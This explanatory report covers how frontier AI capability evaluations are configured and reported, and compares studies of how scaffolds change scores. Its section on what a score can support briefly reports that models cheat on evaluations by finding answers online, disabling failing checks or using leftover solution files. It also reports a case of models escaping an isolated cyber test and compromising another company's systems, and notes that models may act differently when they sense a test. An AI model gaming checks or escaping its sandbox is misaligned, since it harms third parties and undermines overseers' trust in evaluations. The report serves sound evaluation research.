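# How frontier AI evaluations should be reported so that regulators and auditors can compare them

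## What does an evaluation of a frontier AI model measure, and who relies on the report?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Developers, government institutes and outside evaluators test such models for abilities that could do serious harm, for instance in hacking or biology. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Developers publish their results in a model report, which describes the model and its tests. Many developers call this report a system card or model card.

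The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its American counterpart, part of the US standards agency NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

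A published score measures the model together with the whole setup the evaluators used to test it.

### One test from start to finish

Some tests are lists of questions. Others, called agentic tests, require the model to act. In a simplified cyber test, for example, the evaluators build a small network of virtual machines, leave a known security flaw in one of them and hide a string of characters in a file there. The model must find the string and submit it.

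A language model only takes in and puts out text, so it needs other software to act on the network. This software is the scaffold, which many sources call a harness. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools, such as a command line. The model outputs a command, and the scaffold runs it on a machine in the test network and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. The transcript is the full record of what the model read, wrote and did.

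A grader then scores the outcome. In this case, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the submitted string with the hidden one. If an answer can't be checked this way, as with a written plan for an experiment, human experts or a second language model score it against a rubric.

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so evaluators usually run each task several times. Suppose they run 40 tasks five times each, and 90 of the 200 attempts succeed. The average success rate is 45%. If the model solved 26 of the 40 tasks at least once, the same transcripts also give a score of 65% on pass@5, the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), tells evaluators to document both the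 metric and how they combined attempts. The network includes government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. It wrote the guidance mainly for simpler automated tests but says the practices also apply to many agentic ones.

### The configuration behind a score

The evaluators in this example made many choices before the first command ran. Those choices, together with the model, make up the configuration.

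| Part of the configuration | What it covers | How it can move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact trained model, including any further training | An early test version may differ from the released one |
| Scaffold | The software that gives the model prompts, tools, memory and a loop for acting | A missing tool can stop a model that could otherwise finish the task |
| Settings | Token budget, reasoning effort, randomness of output, and the provider that runs the model | A provider may run a compressed copy, or one that can read less text at a time |
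| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters and other measures that stop a model from giving harmful help | A refusal can look like a failure to solve the task |
| Environment | The computers, files, network access and rules within which the model works | Internet access may put the answers within reach |

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates a system's "identity conditions" (its name, version, architecture and any fine-tuning) from its "operational context", which includes the means of access, the settings, the tools and the budget. Readers also need a description of the tasks and the grader, which are part of the test rather than the configuration.

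A change in any row of the table can change the score while the model stays the same. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on a benchmark of tasks that require an agent loop, states that published scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, counts nine aspects of a configuration and treats each as a limit on the results a test can reach. If that is right, improving one aspect does not make up for a restriction in another. For example, a large token budget is of little use to a model that lacks the tool it needs.

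The people who later use a model will not use the evaluators' configuration. A company may put the model into a product with its own scaffold, and an attacker may spend weeks building a better one.

### What a score can support

Evaluators draw several different claims from much the same numbers, and the claims need different evidence.

An evaluation can most easily establish that a model has some capability. If a configuration breaks into the test server, it has shown that it can, even if the scaffold was weak. Cheating can invalidate the result, though. According to the International Network, models may search for the answers online, disable a failing check or find a solution file left in the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a far more serious case, in which models in a cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems of Hugging Face, another AI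 company. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. A score earned that way is poor evidence of skill at the set tasks, although the break-in itself is much better evidence of cyber capability than the score could have been.

It takes a further argument to show that a capability is dangerous. CSIS reserves the word for a capability that materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm, and two of the studies it cites show how much can lie between a test result and a harm. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI made no significant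 difference to whether people completed the multistage work. Studies that compare people with and without a model measure "uplift". CAISSI put draft guidance on them out for public comment in November 2026, under the title of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

Showing that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability is much harder than showing that it has one, and a developer needs to do so if it wants to release a model without extra safeguards. A model may fail a test even if it has the capability, because the prompt was unclear, the budget was too small, the scaffold was faulty or the safeguards produced a refusal. Evaluators address these problems through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, settings or further training to get a model to show the ability being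 tested. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. It cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An evaluator who skips elicitation may therefore considerably underestimate what the model can do.

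A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability when the elicitation is poor. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability, and that a model without it never passes the test. Let *d* be the probability that the elicitation brings out the capability if the model has it. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the capability is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). With good elicitation, say *d* = 0.9, this is about 9%. With poor elicitation, say *d* = 0.3, it is about 41%, compared with 50% before the test. The published score could be zero in both cases, so a reader needs a description of the elicitation to distinguish them.

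METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, allows for this by treating its published numbers as reasonable lower bounds, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes. A claim that a model cannot do something instead requires an upper bound, which is an estimate of the most the model can do when the evaluator elicits its capabilities as well as they can. That estimate depends on which malicious users the evaluator has in mind, since they differ widely in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power, as UK AISI points out.

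Elicitation can also overstate a model's capabilities. If evaluators tune their prompts on the same items they later report, the score will be too high, so the International Network recommends separate items for tuning and for the final result. A harder problem, which prompt tuning does not obviously fix, is that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. This can happen even if the transcript contains no remark about being tested.

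Comparisons between models are a different kind of claim. In a joint preliminary assessment in 2026, for example, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, trails the leading closed US models on cyber capability. Such a ranking requires both scores to fall short of the models' maximums by about the same amount, even if that amount is large. That is hard to know when one team tested model A with its best scaffold and another team tested model B with theirs. The cleanest remedy is to keep everything but the model the same.

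According to the International Network, evaluators should always grade outputs in the same way, but how far they should standardise the prompts and settings that produce those outputs depends on what they want to learn. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a report format in which evaluators explain how uncertainty about the elicitation or the choice of models could change a ranking.

A capability score alone cannot establish that a product is safe enough to release. That judgement also depends on the safeguards, on who gets access and on how much risk is acceptable, which is not a question of measurement. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI, produced findings on both capability and safeguards. On capability, FedScoop reported that the best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. On safeguards, Scale found that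 when models flagged a question as open to misuse, they still answered it in most cases. Capability and safeguards need separate attention because a very capable model behind strong safeguards could be a safer product than a less capable one with none.

Evaluation results may also not hold outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. He still sees some value in them, and thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal.

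### Who reads the reports, and what they decide

The developer is the first to act on the results. If a model is very capable at hacking or biology, the company may add safeguards before the public gets access. If testers see the model lie or do things nobody asked it to do, the company may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests that leads up to the release decision. The people who make that decision can see far more than outsiders can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 committed the company to sharing results with its staff, its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body) and the government, and summaries with the public.

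Governments use results to decide which models need closer attention. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 (2026) sets up a classified benchmark for cyber capability. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before its first release to selected "trusted partners". A model could fall below the threshold because the test configuration elicited its capabilities poorly, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

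CAISSI also helps the administration test models before deployment, as CNA reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports, according to the Associated Press in *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. In the European Union, regulators need evaluation reports to judge whether developers have met their legal duties.

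Auditors have the narrower task of deciding whether a developer's conclusions follow from its evidence, and whether they can vouch for that under their own name. Demand for this work is likely to grow, since six companies pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

Other evaluators use published results to check their own. The International Network advises them to compare their early results with the developer's scores and investigate large gaps, which can mean that a provider is running a degraded copy of the model. This check works only if the developer's report describes the configuration in enough detail to rule out other causes.

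Customers also rely on evaluation reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among their users. These readers want to know whether a system will do a particular job, and a test for dangerous capabilities may tell them little about that. The wider public faces a vaguer but still important decision about how far to trust a company's assurances and whether to ask for regulation.

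### A good report, a good test and a safe model

All these readers can be misled if they assume that a thorough report means a thorough test. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed its limited access, which allowed NPR to report it. Readers can use that disclosure to judge how cautiously to interpret SecureBio's not finding a dangerous capability.

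Careful tests are probably also often poorly documented. System cards can include little detail about how the developer reached its results, so a regulator who sees only the card may be unable to tell a careful test from a careless one.

Good reporting also does not make a model safe. A developer might run an excellent test, describe every part of the configuration and publish the finding that its model can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. The model might then be unfit for release even though the report is very good.

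## How much does the scaffold change the result?

In studies that change only the scaffold, the model's score sometimes barely moves and sometimes falls by half. The size of the change depends mostly on how different the scaffolds are and how well each one suits the model. Almost all of this research uses ordinary coding and assistant tasks, so it is better evidence of how scaffolds affect scores than of how large the effect is in tests of dangerous capabilities.

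### How a scaffold helps or hinders a model

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of coding agents based on their source code, lists 12 dimensions on which scaffolds differ. These differences affect what the model sees, what it can do and what happens when it makes a mistake.

A model can act only through the tools that the scaffold offers, and it may call a tool that isn't there. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a self-hosted model, averaged 65.1 points out of 100 in the OpenCode scaffold and 25.9 in Goose, which has no separate tool for reading text files. Other models read them through the command line, but Qwen made 69 calls to missing tools in 261 inspected runs, nearly all of them attempts to read a file. Those calls occurred in only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole gap. In some other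 runs, Qwen settled the main decisions and then kept going over the details without writing a plan.

Stronger models may cope with fewer tools. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and, in a separate test, the command line. Each time, Claude Opus 5's score on 45 hard programming tasks changed by at most one task.

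The scaffold also controls what the model sees of its earlier steps. A model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the scaffold sends it the history each time, and a long history can exceed the amount of text the model can read at once. When that happens, mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line, stops. Liu and Han found that this ended 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B, compared with at most one in Claude Code or OpenCode, which summarise a long history. This probably lowered the score only slightly, because the model also failed most of those tasks in the other two scaffolds.

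Shortening the history can itself cause problems. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Nanobot scaffold. In 38 of them, Nanobot replaced the result of a tool call with a notice before the model saw the result. In one run, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't start writing its own code until the 46th request.

Scaffolds also differ in whether they let a model recover when something goes wrong. If a response hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Liu and Han tested Qwen3.8-27B on 445 programming tasks and found that 34 attempts in OpenCode ended on a cut-off response, and 33 of those attempts failed. With this model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. On 73 tasks where cut-offs had occurred, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts with a higher limit,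 an increase that falls just short of statistical significance.

More elaborate scaffolds check the model's work before accepting it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, built one that flagged failed commands, edits that had not taken effect, and changes that might break other parts of the program. The model could then fix these problems before submitting its answer.

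The rules for ending an attempt also matter. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) limited two scaffolds, Goose and OpenHands-SDK, to 40 turns per task. Their test software could not set a turn limit for a third, OpenCode, so only the 15-minute time limit applied to it. OpenHands-SDK reached the turn limit on 8 of 50 tasks with one model and 9 with the other. OpenCode used 40 turns or more in 12% of its runs with one model and 29% with the other. A "turn" may also include several calls to the model in one scaffold and only one in another, so two reports that give the same 40-turn limit may have allowed quite different numbers of model calls.

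Finally, a model may do better in a scaffold that resembles the one its developer used in training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the base models' scores varied far less. In an online analysis of public leaderboard data, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note that Claude models do exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. They speculate that Anthropic gains from training the models inside that scaffold, but their data can't confirm it.

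At least one frontier model seems to gain little, if anything, from running in its developer's own scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but that difference could be due to chance.

All these details can change from one version of a scaffold to the next, and popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. A report that gives only the scaffold's name therefore doesn't identify the software that ran the test. Updates may not lower the score, but they can increase token use. Across 35 successive releases of one scaffold, a fixed model's score did not rise significantly, but its token use nearly doubled.

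### What comparisons with a fixed model have found

Vats and Golev tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each combination attempted the same 50 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark once. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two scaffolds. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others, a difference of four tasks. The paper's breakdown of failures lists 17 successes for MiniMax in Goose, but the 38% pass rate implies 19, so a difference of a few tasks is weak evidence that the scaffold affected the result.

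The scaffolds appeared to differ far more in token use, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved. Some of that gap may come from how each scaffold counts tokens, as Vats and Golev note. Their total for Goose with Qwen works out at only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a program that has to send the model its instructions and history every time. Yao and colleagues counted all model input and output, and measured an average of 249,000 tokens per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode. Their models and tasks were different, but a ratio of 1.3 is so far from 40 that the larger figure needs an independent check.

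*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports larger gaps in accuracy. Jason Starace, an independent researcher, ran five models from three companies on 139 questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. He planned three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds. The baseline let the model alternate between reasoning and action, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a complete plan before using any tools. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of the harder questions correctly with the planner, actor and rater, and 56% with the baseline.

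That 28-point gap is hard to interpret. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models broke many runs in the two structured scaffolds. Starace excluded those runs when calculating the gap, which shrinks to 14 points if they count as wrong answers. The baseline also had a different web tool and no text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than the division of labour.

Epoch AI, which runs its own benchmark tests, reported similar numbers in a December 2025 newsletter post. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are maximums, so a typical switch may change the score less.

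The biggest gaps between scaffolds come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. Evaluators had previously tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. On several benchmarks, HAL compares a specialised scaffold with a general-purpose one. Zhang and colleagues cite its figures for a short version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general one. For o4-mini, the gap was almost 48 points.

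A gap that large can mean something in the weaker scaffold doesn't work. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. Errors can also make a model look better than it is, and the team had to discard one scaffold because leaked data had invalidated its results. Liu and Han cite a starker case from another comparison, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

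Using HAL's data, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after accounting for cost and for differences between benchmarks. The data are weak evidence for this, though, because most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. They call the post a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the data analysis under their guidance.

These gaps are hard to interpret without knowing how much a score varies between identical runs. Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in three scaffolds and then repeating runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did changing the scaffold, while changing the model affected 26%. On the larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

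Their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another on the larger set. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference on its own. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Vats and Golev ran each combination only once, as did Yao and colleagues, so some of the smaller gaps they found may also come from variation between runs.

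### When a scaffold helps one model more than another

If a better scaffold raised every model's score by the same amount, rankings would survive a change of scaffold. They can reverse when there is an interaction, which means that the scaffold's effect depends on the model. These invented scores show how:

| Invented scores | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 66% |
| Model B | 52% | 72% |

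Switching from scaffold X to scaffold Y adds 6 points to model A's score and 20 to model B's. The 14-point difference between these gains is the interaction between model and scaffold. Model A leads by 8 points in scaffold X and trails by 6 in scaffold Y. If one developer tests A in X and another tests B in Y, B leads by 12 points in the published scores. If they swap scaffolds, A leads by 14, so a reader can't tell from either pair of scores which model is better.

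In real scores too, the scaffold's effect depends on the model. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna beat Kimi-K3 by 9.5 points in Claude Code and lost to it by 2.6 points in OpenCode. Liu and Han found that OpenCode was the weakest of their three scaffolds for Qwen3.8-27B but the best for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of those tasks in both runs with OpenCode, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent.

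In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace tested more formally whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model. He used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer from the model, the scaffold and the difficulty level, and allows some questions to be harder than others. A version that let each scaffold's effect vary by model fitted the data significantly better than one that assumed the same effect on every model (χ² = 83 with 8 degrees of freedom, *p* < 0.0001). On the harder questions, the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater clearly helped Anthropic's models, but its benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

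The effect of a setting can also depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, the score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds. They used only 45 tasks, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

Some apparent matches between a model and a scaffold don't carry over to new tasks. Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using a single scaffold for all the models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points, though it raised the share of tasks that models completed in full by about 2.5 points.

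The evidence conflicts on whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. Epoch AI reports larger effects for weaker models, and Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, however, Anthropic's models showed this pattern only on the easier questions. With broken runs excluded, the gaps between scaffolds on those questions were 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, they were 26, 22 and 28. One possible explanation is that a scaffold adds little when a model can already solve most of the tasks. If so, results could again depend more on the scaffold whenever evaluators move to harder tests, as they do when models improve.

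### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often changes the result for long tasks and models of similar ability. They reason that the model receives only the information the scaffold passes to it, so it can correct a mistake only if the scaffold returns the error. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but they argue that the response to a mistake depends on the scaffold and doesn't improve with the model. This last claim seems too strong. In Goose, Qwen kept calling a missing file tool while other models found ways around it by themselves, so recovery also depends on the model.

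Zhang and colleagues tested whether scores depend more on the scaffold or the model. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds of their own on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. For each model, they calculated the variance in scores across scaffolds, and for each scaffold, the variance across models. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models. Moving from the barest scaffold to the fullest added 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in any one scaffold were 2.5 to 5 points apart.

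Much of this result follows from the study's design. Zhang and colleagues picked three models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within a point of one another, and built scaffolds that differed a great deal. The most basic scaffold had no summaries, no retries after a failed tool call and no checks. The ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3 without it, so the finding doesn't depend on that scaffold alone. But the ratio describes the models and scaffolds tested, and the team doesn't claim that 7.8 is universal.

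Liu and Han's evidence on rankings is weaker. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The two runs of each combination also never differ by more than a point. This is surprisingly consistent, given that they cite a study in which scores varied by 2.2 to 6 points across ten repeats of one setup on the full benchmark.

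Zhang and colleagues say their claim would be refuted if a grid of comparable models on long tasks showed that the model matters more than the scaffold. Yao and colleagues published scores that allow a rough version of this test. The table gives the average gap between the highest and lowest score, calculated from those scores.

| Part of the grid | Between models in one scaffold | Between scaffolds for one model |
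|---|---|---|
| Eight models reached through their providers, seven scaffolds | 6.7 points | 6.6 points |
| The same eight models, without Nanobot | 6.8 points | 4.5 points |
| All ten models, seven scaffolds | 20.0 points | 9.9 points |

For the eight hosted models, the scaffold and the model matter equally. Without Nanobot, the weakest scaffold overall, the model matters more. Including the two lower-scoring models that the team hosted itself makes the model matter twice as much as the scaffold. Each combination ran only once, so chance inflates all these score differences. Still, the table makes a general answer to the question seem unlikely.

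On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, scores varied more with the model than with the scaffold. Liu and Han report a range of 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. This could be because the models tested differed more from one another than the scaffolds did, even if scaffolds matter as much as Zhang and colleagues believe.

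The large and small gaps between scaffolds are easier to reconcile when we look at what each team compared.

| Source | How the scaffolds differed | Tasks | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | Three open-source products with nearly the same system prompt | 50 command-line tasks | 8 points |
| Liu and Han | Three products as shipped | 445 programming tasks, and 45 harder ones | 9 points, and 14 on the harder tasks |
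| Yao and colleagues | Seven products in their own default style | 274 office and programming tasks | 9.5 points for nine models, 39 for the tenth |
| Zhang and colleagues | From a bare scaffold to one with retries and checks | 100 programming tasks | 13 points |
| *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* | Different division of work and partly different tools | 86 harder assistant questions | 28 points, or 20 (for a different model) with broken runs counted as wrong |
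| Kapoor and colleagues | A specialised scaffold and a general-purpose one | A short set of programming tasks | Almost 48 points |

Gaps tend to be small between mature products and large when one scaffold lacks something that the task or the model needs. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds the same working instructions, which removed a usual difference between scaffolds, so the 8-point gap they found may understate what users of the unmodified products would see.

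The scaffold seems to matter more than the model when the models are close in capability and one scaffold has a serious weakness. This case is important because rankings of leading models often compare close competitors. When the models clearly differ and the scaffolds are all well developed, the model usually matters more.

### What these results can show about dangerous capabilities

Very little of this work touches on dangerous capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues left out cybersecurity because a cybersecurity benchmark was difficult to integrate with their system. Vats and Golev included six tasks in security, forensics and data recovery. They tested two models, so each scaffold had 12 attempts, which is too few to rank the scaffolds. One attempt succeeded in Goose and two in each of the others. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a much larger study of six frontier models on safety benchmarks,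 which found only small scaffold effects when the question format stayed the same. But that study measured how safely models behave, and a scaffold could leave that unchanged while greatly improving their ability to carry out an attack.

The sizes of the gaps therefore don't carry over to tests of dangerous capabilities, though the mechanisms probably do, at least for agentic tests. A model breaking into a server, like one repairing a program, needs suitable tools, a record of what it has tried and a chance to recover from failed commands. A long attack may be even more sensitive to the scaffold, since each additional step adds to the risk that the history overflows the context window or the model gets stuck.

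A scaffold has less to do when a test is a list of questions, which is a common format for testing biological and chemical knowledge. Epoch AI tried different prompts and levels of randomness with one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. A biology test that lets the model search the literature or run software is closer to an agentic test.

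Faults in a scaffold, such as a missing tool or a cut-off response, usually lower the score, making a model look safer than it is. Qwen3.8-27B scores 26 out of 100 in Goose and 65 in OpenCode. If an evaluator had tested it only in Goose, readers could not have told from the reported 26 that the model scores higher in another scaffold.

A scaffold's cost can also affect measured capability. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks. If an evaluator caps spending or tokens, the more expensive scaffold will reach the cap sooner, perhaps before the model has finished.

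Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a result is fragile. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a large gap between the two scores would be a clear sign that the lower one understates what the model can do. A small gap would be less informative, because both scaffolds might lack the same tool.

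## Should models be compared on one common scaffold or each on its best?

Evaluators should run two models in one common scaffold to find out which does better under the same conditions, but fit the scaffold to the model to find out the most it can do. For dangerous capabilities, the most a model can do usually matters more, but many published scores show only how models compare under the same conditions.

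### Why the two aims conflict

Suppose model A could reach a score of *a* with the best possible elicitation, and the evaluator's configuration falls short of that by *g*. For model B, the best possible score is *b* and the shortfall is *h*. The gap between the published scores is then

(*a* − *g*) − (*b* − *h*) = (*a* − *b*) − (*g* − *h*).

A like-for-like comparison, in which everything but the model is the same, does not make *g* and *h* equal. If the common scaffold suits A and hampers B, the published gap overstates A's lead. The result still shows which model does better in that scaffold.

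Tailoring the scaffold to each model is meant to bring both scores close to the best the models can reach. If neither score fell short by more than 3 points, the published gap would be within 3 points of the true one. In practice nobody knows how far each score falls short, and the shortfall depends on how hard the evaluator worked. Suppose models A and B could both reach 70%. A team spends a month on A and gets 68%, then spends an afternoon on B and gets 55%. The 13-point gap comes entirely from the difference in effort. This problem is especially likely when a developer runs the comparison, because it knows its own model better than a competitor's and has more reason to work on it.

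The International Network would keep grading the same whatever the purpose, so the conflict doesn't extend to it. Prompts and settings can vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, since results from a prompt that works badly with the model are weak evidence of its capabilities. The network also notes that elicitation need not aim for maximum performance. Someone measuring typical performance should elicit the model only as well as its real users would.

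In agentic tests, generating an answer and grading it are hard to separate. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that requests a tool but leaves a stray comma in the request. A strict scaffold treats this as a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the request. Even if the final grader is the same, the strict scaffold has already penalised the model for its formatting. The evaluator has to decide whether correct formatting is part of the ability under test.

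### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. The model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, publishes some of the games and keeps a "semi-private" set for its official results.

At first, ARC Prize tested all models with the same system prompt and plain interface. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who build a system for a particular task.

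OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI then turned on two features that it uses in its own products, one that retains the reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with another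 model.

That model was GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested in two scaffolds in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games:

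| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in each column, so they come from runs with different reasoning effort as well as different scaffolds. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at the maximum setting to 80.5 points at the low one. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance, but the gap between the columns is far too large and consistent to be explained that way. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the one that scored 62.7%, at $18,817 compared with $26,098, so lower spending doesn't explain the lower score.

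According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. For assessing risk, the Provider Adapter results seem more relevant, because people who use Astra can have those features too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the features are documented and open to any developer.

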